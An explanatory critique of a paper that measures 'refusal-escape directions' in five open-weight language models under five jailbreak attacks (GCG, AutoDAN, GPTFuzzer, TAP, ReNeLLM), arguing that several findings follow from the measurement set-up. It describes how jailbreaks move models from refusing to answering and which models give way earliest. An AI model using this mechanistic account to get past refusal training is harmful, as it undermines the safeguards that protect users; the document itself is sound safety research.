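The sources can also cancel. If p were a − (4/3)b, the leakage would be −0.8 and the terminal contribution 0.8, so RED would be zero. A model could therefore have a RED of zero at one prompt only because large contributions cancel there, and a change to the prompt that upset this balance would make RED nonzero.

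### Five families of source

To connect these sources to real models, Chen and colleagues apply the same calculation to each operation in a pre-norm transformer, the design of the models they study. Each layer first normalises the hidden state, rescaling each token's vector to a standard size. It then passes the result through self-attention and adds the output to the hidden state from before the normalisation. The layer repeats these steps with an MLP, which processes each token separately, in place of self-attention. A final normalisation follows the last layer.

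Chen and colleagues sort the sources into five families: normalisation, self-attention, MLP, residual wiring (the additions) and the terminal source. Their formulas give each layer two leakage terms from normalisation, one from self-attention, one from the MLP and four from residual wiring. A model with 32 layers therefore has 256 such terms, plus the terminal source and one leakage term from the last normalisation. Gemma 3 models have two extra normalisations in each layer, whose leakage counts towards the normalisation family.

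Normalisation can cause leakage because it makes the entries of a vector depend on each other. For example, normalisation might rescale a vector so that its squared entries average 1. If the vector is (1, 1), raising the left entry by 0.1 before rescaling gives about (1.05, 0.95), and lowering the right entry by 0.1 instead gives almost the same result. If only the left entry carried harmful meaning, lowering the right entry would leave the meaning unchanged but still move the rescaled vector in almost the same way as a harm-related change.

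A residual connection adds a component's output to the original hidden state, and each of these has its own harm-sensitive directions. After the addition, the part of the sensitivity that aligns with harm may not lie within both sets of directions. Chen and colleagues count any such mismatch as residual-wiring leakage.

The small network shows how this affects the labels. Its output is the original (a, b) plus a correction of (0.5b, 0). If self-attention computes this correction and normalisation is ignored, Chen and colleagues' formulas assign the whole 0.3 of leakage to residual wiring, even though b would not reach p without self-attention. Under these formulas, leakage counts as attention leakage only if it passes through harm-sensitive directions in self-attention's output, and there are none here because the correction doesn't depend on a. The name of a family indicates where two sets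 of directions fail to match, which need not be the component that carries the influence.

Chen and colleagues single out normalisation, residual wiring and the terminal source because, they argue, a model cannot adjust these sources directly. Each is zero only if the directions around it happen to be compatible. The terminal source, for example, is zero only if Y lies inside U_T. If such a condition fails at even one input in the region they consider, then any input there where that source is zero has others arbitrarily close where it is nonzero.

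The proof assumes that the quantities are real-analytic, which means that a power series describes them around every point. Such a function can't be zero throughout a small patch of a connected region unless it is zero in the whole region. The result gives no minimum size, so a source of 0.000001 counts as nonzero, and nonzero sources can still cancel. Chen and colleagues use the result to argue that removing RED completely can conflict with preserving a model's useful behaviour.

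### What the mathematics proves and what it assumes

For any fixed U and Y, the sources add up exactly to RED. The derivation requires only that U be carried forward by the rule Uₜ₊₁ = JₜUₜ, not that U represent harm, so it works just as well for directions that make a prompt more polite or for directions chosen at random. If U in the small network consisted of the multiples of (0, 1), RED would be (0.6, 0), of which 0.44 would be leakage and 0.16 terminal, and the sum would still be exact. The identity is therefore no evidence that RED is related to jailbreaks. That depends on whether U captures the harmful meaning.

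The choice of U can greatly change the length of RED. If U consisted of the multiples of (0.6, 0.8), the length of RED would fall from 1.1 to 0.18. If U is too narrow, RED will include changes that alter the prompt's meaning. This is a serious risk because a 20-token prompt with 4,000 numbers per token can change in 80,000 independent directions. If U covered just one of these and had no special relation to J∗Y, RED would be nearly as long as J∗Y.

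The split between leakage and the terminal source also depends on how the model represents information. Another network could have the final hidden state (a, b) and an output layer adjusted to keep the signal at 0.6a + 1.1b. Refusal and harm would depend on the prompt exactly as before, and RED would still be (0, 1.1), but this network would have no leakage, and the terminal source would account for all of RED.

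Real models have some of the same freedom. The last normalisation multiplies each number by a learned constant, and a developer could move these constants into the output layer without changing the model's predictions. This would change the final hidden state and, in general, the terminal source. A large terminal source thus partly reflects the coordinates in which the model stores its final hidden state, which makes it weaker evidence of a side-channel than the name suggests.

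Experimental evidence supports the idea that a small linear subspace could represent harmful meaning. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as weapons and employment scams, on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 55 directions were nearly the same. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their combined squared size.

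But when Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the hidden states and trained new probes, the new ones were also highly accurate. They suggest that the model may represent each kind of harm nonlinearly. It could also store the same information in several linear directions, in which case a subspace would still capture it but would need more than one dimension. Removing all 55 original directions only raised the rate of safe responses to harmful prompts from 89% to 91%, so these directions seem to leave out much of what affects the model's behaviour.

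Shah and colleagues used only 10 harmful prompts for each kind of harm and 10 safe ones for comparison, so a probe could succeed by detecting incidental differences between them. The probes' average accuracy fell from 90% on similar data to 65% on harmful and safe prompts from other sources.

Even a perfect probe might not identify Uₜ, the subspace that the decomposition needs. A probe finds a direction from which harm can be read, whereas Uₜ contains the directions in which harm-related changes move the hidden state. In the small network, the harm-related number is a = p − 0.5q, so a probe that recovered it exactly would point along (1, −0.5), but U₁ points along (1, 0).

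Chen and colleagues acknowledge that harmful meaning may depend on higher-order or nonlocal structure that their assumption leaves out. Suppose harm depended on the product ab, where a and b represent two phrases that are harmless separately but dangerous together. At (0, 0), a small change to either number alone would leave the product at zero, so its gradient would be zero and there would be no first-order direction to put in U, even though raising both numbers to 1 would change the meaning. Near such an input, the start of a real change in meaning could therefore count as an escape from refusal under the theory.

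Researchers can define sensitivity to harm without referring to refusal. *J-Anchor* (2026), which proposes a defence against jailbreaks, builds one subspace from the hidden-state directions associated with words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and another from those associated with words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". A vocabulary-based subspace would miss harm that the model represents without these words, and researchers would still need to translate it into changes to the input embeddings. But they could use it to test whether refusal and harm vary independently, whereas in their experiments Chen and colleagues derive U from the model's sensitivity along Y.

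## What the experiments on harmful prompts and jailbreaks found

The theory applies to any path, any answer-versus-refusal direction Y and any harmful-semantics subspace U, but measuring RED in real models requires choosing one of each. Chen and colleagues chose them separately for every pair of prompts, then examined RED at the harmful prompt and along the path to its jailbreak.

### Models, attacks and the judge

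The experiments cover five models: Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the chat versions of Google's Gemma 3 4B and 12B. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Computing J∗Y requires access to a model's weights, and anyone can download the weights of these five.

The harmful requests came from five public collections that researchers use to test refusal: AdvBench, StrongREJECT, MaliciousInstruct, HarmBench and JBB-Behaviors. Chen and colleagues tested five models against five attacks. For each combination, they gathered 100 pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the jailbreak, for a total of 2,500 pairs.

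The attacks fall into two groups, and the difference between them matters for the measurements. GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer leave the harmful request intact and add text around it. TAP and ReNeLLM reword the request but keep its meaning.

To decide whether a model had refused, Chen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a language model trained to moderate other models' output. Given a prompt and a response, it separately labels whether the response is safe, what category of harm it falls under, and whether it is a refusal. In an example from its developer, Alibaba's Qwen team, a model declines a request for help making a bomb, and Qwen3Guard labels the response "Safe", with no category of harm, and "Refusal: Yes".

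Chen and colleagues judged jailbreaks only by the refusal field, counting "Refusal: No" as a success and "Refusal: Yes" as a failure. A harmless reply that didn't refuse would therefore also have counted as a success.

The measurements take a lot of computation. On a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor, the full experiment on the 100 AutoDAN pairs took about 18 hours for Qwen3-4B and 50 hours for Gemma 3 12B.

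### Turning two prompts into a path

A harmful prompt and its jailbreak usually have different numbers of tokens, so the first step was to align them. The procedure matches the longest run of tokens that the two prompts share, then repeats the search in the text on either side. Where the remaining stretches share no token, it matches the two tokens whose embeddings have the largest inner product (the sum of the products of corresponding entries) and continues on either side of them. For each token still unmatched, it adds an all-zero row to the other prompt as a placeholder.

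Suppose the harmful prompt is the tokens A B C D, and an attack turns it into P Q A B C D R. The longest run of tokens they share is A B C D, so the harmful prompt gets two placeholders in front and one at the end. Both prompts then have seven rows.

If the attack instead rewrites the prompt as P A B S D, the longest shared run is A B. To the left of that run, P has no match, so the procedure adds a placeholder to the harmful prompt. To the right, it compares C D with S D, matches the two Ds, and pairs C with S because nothing else remains. The padded harmful prompt is then a placeholder followed by A B C D, and each of its rows has a counterpart in P A B S D.

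The path is then the straight line between the two aligned matrices. If η is the proportion of the path covered, from 0 to 1, the input at each point is

X(η) = X(0) + η (X(1) − X(0))

In the first example, the rows for A, B, C and D never change, while the rows for P, Q and R start at zero and grow steadily. If the embedding of P is (0.8, −0.4), its row is (0.04, −0.02) after 5% of the path and (0.4, −0.2) halfway along. In the second example, the row for C also changes gradually into the row for S. If C is (0.2, 0.6) and S is (0.4, 0.2), the halfway row is (0.3, 0.4), which may not match any token's embedding.

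Chen and colleagues designed the alignment to keep as much of the harmful wording as possible in place, so that the path would approximately preserve the harmful meaning. They used zero rows as filler because a real token would have added its own meaning. Because the path is straight, its rate of change, X′, is constant. It equals X(1) − X(0), which is zero in every row that the two prompts share.

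### Choosing Y and U

Chen and colleagues map the difference in logits between the two prompts back through the output layer. They multiply each token's row of that layer by the change in the token's logit, then add up the results to get the direction of Y.

In the earlier example with two possible first tokens, the difference was (−2, 2). Suppose the final hidden state has two numbers, p and q, and the output layer computes the refusal logit as p and the answer logit as 0.5p + q. Mapping the difference back gives

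−2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.5, 1) = (−1, 2)

Scaled to length 1, the direction is about (−0.45, 0.89). Adding it to the hidden state lowers the refusal logit by 0.45 and raises the answer logit by 0.67, so it points from refusing toward answering. A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and every one contributes to the difference, including those unrelated to refusal.

The first response token depends only on the final hidden state of the last prompt token, so Y is a matrix with this direction in its last row and zeros in all the others. Each pair of prompts has its own Y, even when two jailbreaks start from the same harmful request.

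The choice of U matters most because RED is the part of the input sensitivity that lies outside U. Chen and colleagues compute J∗Y at the harmful prompt, before adding any placeholders, and define U as all multiples of the result. They argue that an aligned model's decision to refuse a plain harmful request should depend mainly on how it interprets the harm, so the changes that would most affect the decision would also most affect the interpretation. In support, they cite an earlier finding that safety training ties refusal to models' existing ability to recognize harm.

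This U is one-dimensional. Chen and colleagues extend it to the padded prompt by inserting zeros in the placeholder rows. They keep U fixed along the whole path, although the theory allows it to change from point to point.

They decided against using a probe for harmfulness because it might be unstable or might not reflect what causes the model's behaviour. They describe their choices as one controlled way to apply the theory and suggest that later work construct U independently, for example from contrasts between harmful and harmless prompts.

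### RED at the harmful prompt

At the unpadded harmful prompt, U is defined as the set of multiples of J∗Y, so J∗Y lies inside U. Removing the part inside U leaves nothing, so RED is zero for every pair. Chen and colleagues use this as a baseline and then measure the effect of adding the placeholders.

The individual sources are not zero even at the baseline. The small network from the previous section is an example. Its input sensitivity was (0.6, 1.1), so under this rule U consists of the multiples of that vector. The network maps U to the multiples of (1.15, 1.1), which do not include Y = (0.6, 0.8). The terminal source is therefore nonzero, and carrying it back to the input gives about (−0.11, 0.06). The leakage is about (0.11, −0.06), and the two cancel exactly.

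Chen and colleagues found the same kind of cancellation in all five models, with normalisation, self-attention, the MLPs, residual wiring and the terminal source making nonzero contributions that summed to zero. To display these contributions, they had to choose a direction to measure along. Because RED was zero, they used the first coordinate of the input. In the small network, measuring along that coordinate would show leakage of 0.11 and a terminal contribution of −0.11.

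After padding, the contributions no longer cancel. Suppose that the small network's prompt gains a placeholder, and that the signal along Y would rise by 0.5 times any small increase in the placeholder's first number and fall by 0.3 times any small increase in its second. If the sensitivity of the original token stays at (0.6, 1.1), the full sensitivity now has two rows:

- placeholder: (0.5, −0.3)
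- original token: (0.6, 1.1)

U has zeros in the placeholder's row and multiples of (0.6, 1.1) in the other. Removing the part inside U leaves (0.5, −0.3) in the placeholder's row and zeros in the other row, so RED has a length of about 0.58. In a real model, self-attention connects the tokens, so adding a placeholder would also change the sensitivity of the original tokens, and some of that change could enter RED.

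After padding, RED became clearly nonzero in all five models, although its scale varied between model families. According to Chen and colleagues, the added rows open new channels through which leakage and terminal sources can reach the input, so contributions that used to offset each other no longer do.

For the padded prompts, they measured the contribution of each of the five source families along RED itself, so the contributions add up to the length of RED. If RED had length 10 and the terminal source contributed 6, the other four families together would contribute 4, and some of those four contributions could be negative. All five families made observable contributions, and the terminal source's was the most prominent and most stable. The bars for the unpadded and padded prompts are not on a common scale, because the unpadded bars cover only one of the many thousands of coordinates in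 the input.

Chen and colleagues regard the terminal source as a side-channel, so they treat its size as evidence about how the models fail. They conclude that the influence of the model's harm interpretation on refusal is often fairly robust, but that the models also have substantial side-channels alongside it. They suggest that these side-channels help explain attacks that work through competing objectives.

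The padded harmful prompt contains none of the jailbreak's words, but the measurement still depends on the jailbreak, which determines how many placeholders there are, where they go, and which direction counts as Y.

### How early on the path the model answers

For each pair, Chen and colleagues next gave the model inputs from partway along the line and recorded the earliest point at which the judge counted the response as a successful jailbreak. This measures what the model writes and does not depend on Y or U.

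Across all models and attacks, a substantial fraction of cases succeeded in the first half of the path, and many within the first 5%. When an attack adds text around an intact request, the input at 5% still contains the request unchanged, and each added token's embedding is at 5% of its full size. The effect on the model may be larger than 5% suggests, because normalisation in the first layer rescales small embeddings toward a standard size.

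Many of the early successes came from the two Qwen3 models, whose behaviour often changed within the first 5% of the way along. Llama-3.1-8B and the two Gemma models typically began to answer later, often between 20% and 60%. Chen and colleagues infer that, under their reference choices, the safety training of the Qwen3 models is more vulnerable to small changes around the harmful prompt. Model size does not seem to explain the difference, since both the 4-billion and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models often changed early and neither of the similarly sized Gemma models did.

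The attacks also differed in where along the path they first succeeded. With AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer, TAP and ReNeLLM, many cases succeeded near the start. With GCG, which adds an optimised suffix, the points of first success were more spread out. Chen and colleagues suggest that a nonsensical suffix may rely more on the completed prompt. This would make sense because GCG selects actual tokens for their combined effect and never tests them at partial strength. A story or a template might start to work before its tokens reach full strength.

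None of these intermediate inputs is a usable jailbreak, but Chen and colleagues take the early successes as a reason to study the path to the finished prompt as well as the prompt itself.

### Selecting four points on the path

RED changes along the path, and so does its share of the movement toward answering. Chen and colleagues measured both at four points for each pair. They placed the points according to the size of the signal along Y, which may barely change for much of the path and then rise steeply. Evenly spaced points could have missed this transition.

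They first evaluate the signal on a grid of points along the path. The active part of the path ends at the first grid point where the signal reaches its value at the jailbreak. It begins at the last grid point before that where the signal is no higher than at the harmful prompt. They then repeatedly halve the interval with the largest change in the signal, which makes the grid finer where the signal changes fastest. From this grid they choose points where about 25%, 50% and 75% of the change has occurred.

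For example, suppose the signal starts at 2, dips to 1.5, and returns to 2 after 20% of the path. It reaches 4 at 40%, 6 at 50%, 8 at 60% and 10 at 70%, then rises to 11 and falls back to 10 at the jailbreak. The signal rises by 8 over the active part, which runs from 20% to 70%, and the four points are at 20%, 40%, 50% and 60%.

Chen and colleagues measure only the part of the path where the model is moving toward answering. They leave out the opening stretch, where the signal has made no net progress, and the stretch after the signal has reached its final value, which includes the point at 70%.

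### How much of the movement RED accounts for

At each of the four points, Chen and colleagues computed the signed ratio

ρ_R = ⟨X′, R⟩ / ⟨X′, J∗Y⟩

ρ_R is the share due to RED described earlier, measured at a single point instead of over the whole path. If the signal is rising at a rate of 2 and RED accounts for 1.9 of that, ρ_R is 0.95. The remaining 0.1 comes from movement inside U, which is assumed to change how the model interprets the harm.

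The ratio can be below 0 or above 1. If RED raises the signal at a rate of 2.5 while the movement inside U lowers it at 0.5, the total is still 2 and ρ_R is 1.25. The ratio would be negative if RED pushed the signal in the opposite direction to the overall movement.

ρ_R stayed close to 1 for every model and every attack, including the attacks that reword the request and GCG, even though GCG's points of first success were more spread out. Chen and colleagues conclude that refusal-escape directions (RED) account for most of the local shift from refusing to answering. However, their choice of U makes a value near 1 more likely wherever an attack works by adding text.

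They then divided the numerator among the five families of sources. In the example with a rate of 1.9, the terminal source might contribute 1.4, normalisation 0.5, self-attention 0.2, the MLPs 0.1 and residual wiring −0.3. A family with a positive value pushes the model toward answering at that point on the path, and one with a negative value pushes it toward refusal.

The terminal source was the most consistently positive of the five across both models and attacks. The contributions of the others varied more, and one of them could make a large contribution in one case and oppose the movement in the next.

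The contributions were generally larger in the two Qwen3 models than in Llama and Gemma. Chen and colleagues connect this with the earlier successes on Qwen3. They reason that if each small step along the path affects the signal more, the model should need fewer steps before it answers. The comparison is only rough, because the size of a contribution also depends on the scale of a model's final hidden state.

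### From the measurements to the claim about jailbreaks

Chen and colleagues combine these results to argue that jailbreaks use weaknesses already present around the harmful request. They start from the padded harmful prompt, where RED is nonzero before any jailbreak text is added. Small changes there could therefore move the model toward answering without changing its interpretation of the harm, under their definition of U.

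Because ρ_R is close to 1 at the selected points, the paper concludes that refusal-escape directions (RED) account for most of the movement along the path toward answering, and that changes in how the model interprets the harm account for little of it.

The terminal source makes the most prominent contribution to RED at the padded harmful prompt, and its contribution is also the most consistently positive along the path. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the jailbreak continues to use a side-channel that was there at the start. Their results show that the same type of source contributes at both stages, but they do not report how closely the direction of RED at the harmful prompt matches its direction later on the path.

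From this they infer that successful jailbreaks "can be understood as" exploiting directions "already visible at harmful inputs", especially through the terminal source, and need not create a separate mechanism. They conclude that developers should collect finished jailbreaks and train models to refuse them, but that safety training should also try to suppress RED around harmful prompts, especially the terminal source.

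## How much of the result follows from the way it is measured

Much of the case that jailbreaks exploit refusal-escape directions (RED) depends on the signed ratio ρ_R. Chen and colleagues found it close to 1 for every model and attack, and concluded that RED accounts for most of the shift from refusing to answering. But for three of the five attacks, the way they chose U and built the path makes the ratio 1 whatever the model does.

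Nobody seems to have published a rebuttal that makes this point, and there is little outside discussion of the paper. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, a forum post, cites it as evidence that suppressing refusal alone can be enough to jailbreak a model, but the paper has no experiment that suppresses anything. The objections here are based on the paper's own definitions, and most need only arithmetic.

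### Why added text gives a ratio of 1

In the experiments, U is one-dimensional. If u is the vector of length 1 along it, then

R = J∗Y − ⟨J∗Y, u⟩ u

Substituting this into the definition of the ratio gives

ρ_R = ⟨X′, R⟩ / ⟨X′, J∗Y⟩ = 1 − ⟨J∗Y, u⟩⟨X′, u⟩ / ⟨X′, J∗Y⟩

The ratio can therefore differ from 1 only if the path moves along u.

GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer only add text around the request, so X′ is zero in the rows for the original tokens, and u is zero by construction in the placeholder rows. Either X′ or u is therefore zero in every row, so ⟨X′, u⟩ = 0 and ρ_R is exactly 1.

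The argument doesn't depend on any property of the model. A network with random weights, which never learned to refuse, would also give a ratio of 1 at every point where the signal was changing. The argument does assume that the alignment matches every original token. The tokenizer may split the text differently where the request meets the added words, which could change a token at the edge of the request and move the ratio slightly away from 1.

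The value means little in these cases, as a toy example shows. Suppose a prompt has one original token and one placeholder, each embedded as a single number, and J∗Y is (0.6, 1.1), with the original token first. Then u is (1, 0) and RED is (0, 1.1).

| Change to the prompt, X′ | Movement along Y | Part due to RED | ρ_R |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1 |
| (0, −3) | −3.3 | −3.3 | 1 |
| (1, 3) | 3.9 | 3.3 | 0.85 |

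The first change weakens refusal and the second strengthens it, but both give a ratio of 1. Only the third, which also alters the original token, gives a different ratio. A suffix that failed to jailbreak the model would therefore have the same ratio as one that succeeded.

The ratio also stays at 1 when the added words change the meaning. Suppose they turn a request for help with a crime into a question about how to prevent it. The request is no longer harmful, so the model should answer it. But the new words all go into placeholder rows, so the measurement attributes the whole change to directions that supposedly preserve the harmful meaning.

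*LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) distinguishes refusal failure, in which the model recognises that a request is harmful but does not refuse, from semantic evasion, in which the request never triggers the model's safety behaviour. When an attack only adds text, both would give a ρ_R of 1, so it cannot help decide whether the model still represents the request as harmful.

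The three attacks supply 1,500 of the 2,500 pairs, so most of the pooled result was settled before anyone ran a model.

### The two attacks that could have given another answer

TAP and ReNeLLM reword the request, so X′ is nonzero in some of the rows where u is nonzero, and their ratios could have come out well below 1. Chen and colleagues plot the ratio for each attack, but in the text they give no numbers and describe it as close to 1 in every case. The three attacks that add text should have ratios of 1 with almost no spread, so the informative part of the plot is how far the TAP and ReNeLLM ratios spread, and in which direction.

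Even a ratio near 1 for these two attacks would need careful interpretation. ReNeLLM places the reworded request inside a scenario, which can add many more tokens than it replaces. In the toy example, the change (1, 3) gives a ratio of 0.85, but (1, 30) gives 0.98. A long scenario could therefore hide the effect of the rewording. Computing the ratio over only the reworded rows would avoid this.

A second reason is the size of the input space. Written with cosines, the formula becomes

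ρ_R = 1 − cos(J∗Y, u) × cos(X′, u) / cos(X′, J∗Y)

A random direction in the 80,000 dimensions of the earlier 20-token prompt typically has a cosine of about 0.0035 with any given vector. If the path and the input sensitivity had a cosine of 0.05, a random u would give a ratio of about 0.9998. So a subspace unrelated to harm would produce almost the same ratio as one that captured it perfectly. The paper reports no comparison with a random U.

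The definition causes a different problem when an attack only swaps words. If the reworded prompt has as many tokens as the original, and the alignment pairs them all without placeholders, the path starts at the plain harmful prompt, where RED and the ratio ρ_R are both zero by construction. So at the start of the path, the ratio is 1 for an attack that only adds text and 0 for one that only swaps words, regardless of how the model computes refusal.

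For a swap-only attack, the ratio can rise above 0 only if J∗Y turns away from its direction at the plain prompt. A high ratio later would show that the model had become sensitive to different changes, which seems more like a new route than an old one. Chen and colleagues could reply that the sensitivity at the plain prompt represents harm, so a jailbreak that preserves the harmful meaning should move away from it. Which reading is right depends on whether U represents harm, and we can't tell that from the ratio.

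### What was there before the jailbreak

The claim that escape directions are "already visible at harmful inputs" is based on RED being nonzero at the padded harmful prompt. But the number and position of the placeholders in that prompt depend on the jailbreak. Two jailbreaks of the same request would give different padded prompts, and RED would differ between them. A developer who had only the plain request would not know which padded prompt to examine.

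RED is nonzero there partly because Chen and colleagues computed U before adding the placeholders. If they had computed it afterwards by the same rule, U in the toy example would consist of the multiples of (0.6, 1.1), and RED would be zero again. So whether the harmful prompt has an escape direction depends on the order of these two steps.

Putting zeros in the placeholder rows of u assumes that, at least to first order, nothing an attacker writes there could make the request more or less harmful. All sensitivity at the placeholders then counts as escape. But U is supposed to contain the changes that would affect the meaning, and the words that fill an empty row can change the meaning of the whole prompt, even though the row itself stands for no word and so seems to have no harmful meaning.

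The zeros also inflate that sensitivity. The formula that Chen and colleagues give for RMSNorm, a common kind of normalisation, divides each token's vector by

√(r² + ε)

where r is the root mean square of the vector's entries and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose ε is 0.000001 and an ordinary embedding has r = 0.02. A small change to the ordinary embedding gets divided by about 0.02, which multiplies it by 50. (The formula also removes most of any change that merely lengthens the vector.) A small change to a row of zeros gets divided by 0.001, which multiplies it by 1,000. Other things being equal, the model would be 20 times as sensitive to the placeholder as to the real token.

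This would happen with both harmful and harmless prompts in any model that normalises its input in this way, even one that never refuses. A large RED after padding may therefore reflect the rows of zeros more than safety training. The actual factor depends on ε and the size of the embeddings, so it is worth measuring in each of the five models.

Nor are placeholders inert. Self-attention divides each token's attention among the tokens before it and itself, in proportion to e raised to a score. In an attention layer without constant terms, a row of zeros gets a score of 0, which still earns it a share. Suppose the last token gives two real tokens a score of 2 each and there are no others. They receive all of its attention. With 20 placeholders, they receive only

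2e² / (2e² + 20) ≈ 0.42

of it, and the rest goes to rows that carry no information. A template can add hundreds of tokens, so padding alone might noticeably weaken the influence of the harmful request. Chen and colleagues don't report whether the models still refused the padded prompts.

### Whether the jailbreak keeps to the starting direction

Even if RED at the padded prompt reflects a real weakness, the ratio cannot show whether the jailbreak keeps using it, because the ratio compares the path at each point with whatever direction exists there.

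Suppose a prompt has one original token and two placeholders, and a jailbreak changes it by (0, 1, 1). At the start, RED might be (0, 1.1, 0.1), so nearly all of the rise in the signal comes from the first placeholder. Halfway along, RED might be (0, 0.1, 1.1), so nearly all of the rise comes from the second. The signal rises at a rate of 1.2 and the ratio is 1 at both points, but the cosine between the two RED directions is only 0.18. By the time the model begins to answer, the jailbreak would rely mainly on a sensitivity that was barely present at the start.

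Chen and colleagues had the data to compare the starting direction with the later ones but report no cosine similarity between them. They find that the terminal source is prominent at both stages, but this does not show that the directions are similar, because two very different directions can both come mainly from that source.

Another check would be to test how well the starting direction, held fixed, predicts the later movement. Rows of zeros make a good prediction unlikely. Suppose the signal depended on a single added number x through normalisation alone, as x/√(x² + ε), with the same ε as before. At x = 0 the slope is 1,000, so the starting gradient predicts that raising x to 0.02 will raise the signal by 20. The actual rise is just under 1. Even if the starting direction were right, its length would be a poor measure of how far the completed jailbreak moves the model.

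### A direction defined by its own success

The answer-versus-refusal direction Y also comes from the jailbreak. Because Chen and colleagues derive it from the logit difference between the two prompts, the net movement along Y from the plain prompt to the jailbreak is always positive. If Δh is the change in the last token's final hidden state and W is the output layer, the logit difference is v = WΔh, and Y points along Wᵀv, where Wᵀ is the transpose of W. Before scaling Y to length 1, the movement along it is

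⟨Δh, Wᵀv⟩ = ⟨WΔh, v⟩ = ⟨v, v⟩

which is a sum of squares and so can't be negative.

An attack that backfired would also appear to move the model "toward answering". In the example with two possible first tokens, the plain request had a refusal logit of 3 and an answer logit of 1. Suppose an attempted jailbreak changes these to 4 and 0, raising the probability of refusal from 0.88 to 0.98. The logits change by (1, −1), so the movement along the Y defined by this pair of prompts, before scaling, is 1 + 1 = 2. This positive value would be labelled as movement toward answering, even though Y points toward refusal in this case.

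In the study, the models did answer the finished jailbreaks, so the label is probably right for most pairs. But Y can also reflect differences in style, such as the in-character opening that a role-play prompt may produce. In the study of Llama 3 8B described earlier, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the smaller safety-related directions included ones for role-playing and hypothetical narrative, the features that such attacks use. Padding can also alter the hidden states at the two ends, which makes the identity approximate on the padded path.

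Some evidence also supports treating refusal as one-dimensional. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied eleven categories of refusal and non-compliance, including safety refusals, unsupported requests and over-refusal. Each category had its own direction in the hidden states, but steering along any of them gave nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. This suggests that a single Y may capture whether a model refuses, although a Y taken from one pair of prompts could also capture differences in style.

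### Why the terminal source looks large

A one-dimensional U makes a prominent terminal source likely. U is still at most one direction when carried forward to the final hidden state, and the terminal source is whatever part of Y lies outside that direction. If the cosine between Y and the direction is 0.3, the direction covers 0.3² = 9% of Y's squared length, and the other 91% counts as terminal source. Chen and colleagues treat the terminal source's prominence as a sign that models have a side-channel that bypasses their interpretation of harm, but the dimension of U is a simpler explanation.

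A cosine of 0.3 may be too high. Y is nonzero only in the row for the last token, but changing the prompt can affect the final hidden states of many tokens. Suppose U's direction spreads its squared length evenly over 20 tokens, and its last row has a cosine of 0.3 with Y. The cosine between the full matrices is then 0.3 × √(1/20), or about 0.07, and the terminal source holds more than 99% of the squared length. Most of that share would come from comparing a matrix with 20 nonzero rows to one with a single nonzero row.

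These percentages apply at the final hidden state. Going back to the input can shrink the terminal source and enlarge the leakage, so the measured contributions could have differed from this pattern. But if U had been a random direction, it would have covered almost none of Y, and the terminal source would have accounted for nearly all of RED. The terminal source's large share is therefore weak evidence that models bypass harm in particular.

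The consistently positive sign of the terminal source has a similar explanation. If the terminal source makes up nearly all of RED, its contribution along the path will be close to the total movement along Y. That movement is positive overall because of how Y is defined, and the sampling procedure picks points from the part of the path where the signal rises. The terminal source should therefore be positive at most of these points, even for prompts unrelated to jailbreaks.

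### What the points between two prompts represent

The early successes are harder to dismiss, since they depend on what the model writes and require no choice of U or Y. But "5% of the path" is misleading when the path starts from rows of zeros. With ε at 0.000001 and a full-size embedding of r = 0.02, a token at 5% strength has r = 0.001. Normalisation then brings it to

0.001 / √(0.001² + 0.000001) ≈ 0.71

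of the standard size, compared with almost 1 for the finished token. So the first attention layer would already receive the added word at 71% strength, pointing in the same direction as the real word. The unnormalised embedding that passes along the residual connection would still be small, so the input is not equivalent to the finished jailbreak. It may be much closer to it than to the plain request, however.

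This could also affect the comparison between models. If ε were 0.00001, the same token would arrive at only 30% strength. Two models with identical safety training could therefore start answering at different points because they differ in ε or in the size of their embeddings. Chen and colleagues attribute the earlier successes on Qwen3 to safety training that is more vulnerable to local changes, but they would need to rule out this alternative.

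In the rewriting attacks, even the end of the path may not be the actual jailbreak. Where the original request has tokens that the reworded one lacks, the alignment inserts placeholders into the jailbreak. The embeddings of those tokens shrink to zero along the path, so it ends at a version of the jailbreak with added rows of zeros. The algorithm also pairs different words by the inner product of their embeddings, which favours embeddings with large norms as well as similar ones. Paired words may therefore have little to do with each other, and their midpoint may not preserve the meaning of either.

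Any division of the movement between harm and escape also depends on the route. Suppose a is the part of the prompt that carries the harm, b is everything else, and the signal is ab. A jailbreak moves (a, b) from (1, 0) to (2, 1), which raises the signal from 0 to 2. The share due to b is

- 50% if b changes first and a changes afterwards
- 75% along a straight line
- 100% if a changes first and b changes afterwards

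All three routes connect the same two prompts in the same model. A straight line is a reasonable convention, but an attacker submits the finished text without following any of these routes, so there is no true path to check the result against.

### When a response counts as a jailbreak

The judge's label affects both the choice of pairs and the point of first success. Any response that isn't a refusal counts as a success, so general safety advice, a misunderstanding of the request, or an agreement to help followed by something useless could all count. This is a known problem, and the paper behind StrongREJECT, one of the five prompt collections in the study, has the phrase "empty jailbreaks" in its title.

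The problem is likely to be worse for inputs from the middle of a path. A model that receives half-strength embeddings may write about something unrelated to the request, which isn't a refusal either. Some of the successes in the first 5% could be off-topic responses like this. The protocol also gives the judge both the jailbreak prompt and the response. An intermediate input has no text, so the judge presumably received the finished jailbreak, although the model had received something different.

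Qwen3Guard also labels safety separately, so it would have been easy to require that a response be both "not a refusal" and "unsafe". This stricter rule would remove many harmless replies, though a response labeled unsafe may still be useless or fail to address the original request. Having people check a sample would show how often the labels were wrong.

### The case for these choices, and the controls they need

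Chen and colleagues repeatedly limit their claims to these choices. They worry that a separate probe might be unreliable. Shah and colleagues' probes lost accuracy on prompts from other sources, which suggests that this concern is serious. Chen and colleagues build Y and U from each pair's own logits and gradients, so they don't need to train anything.

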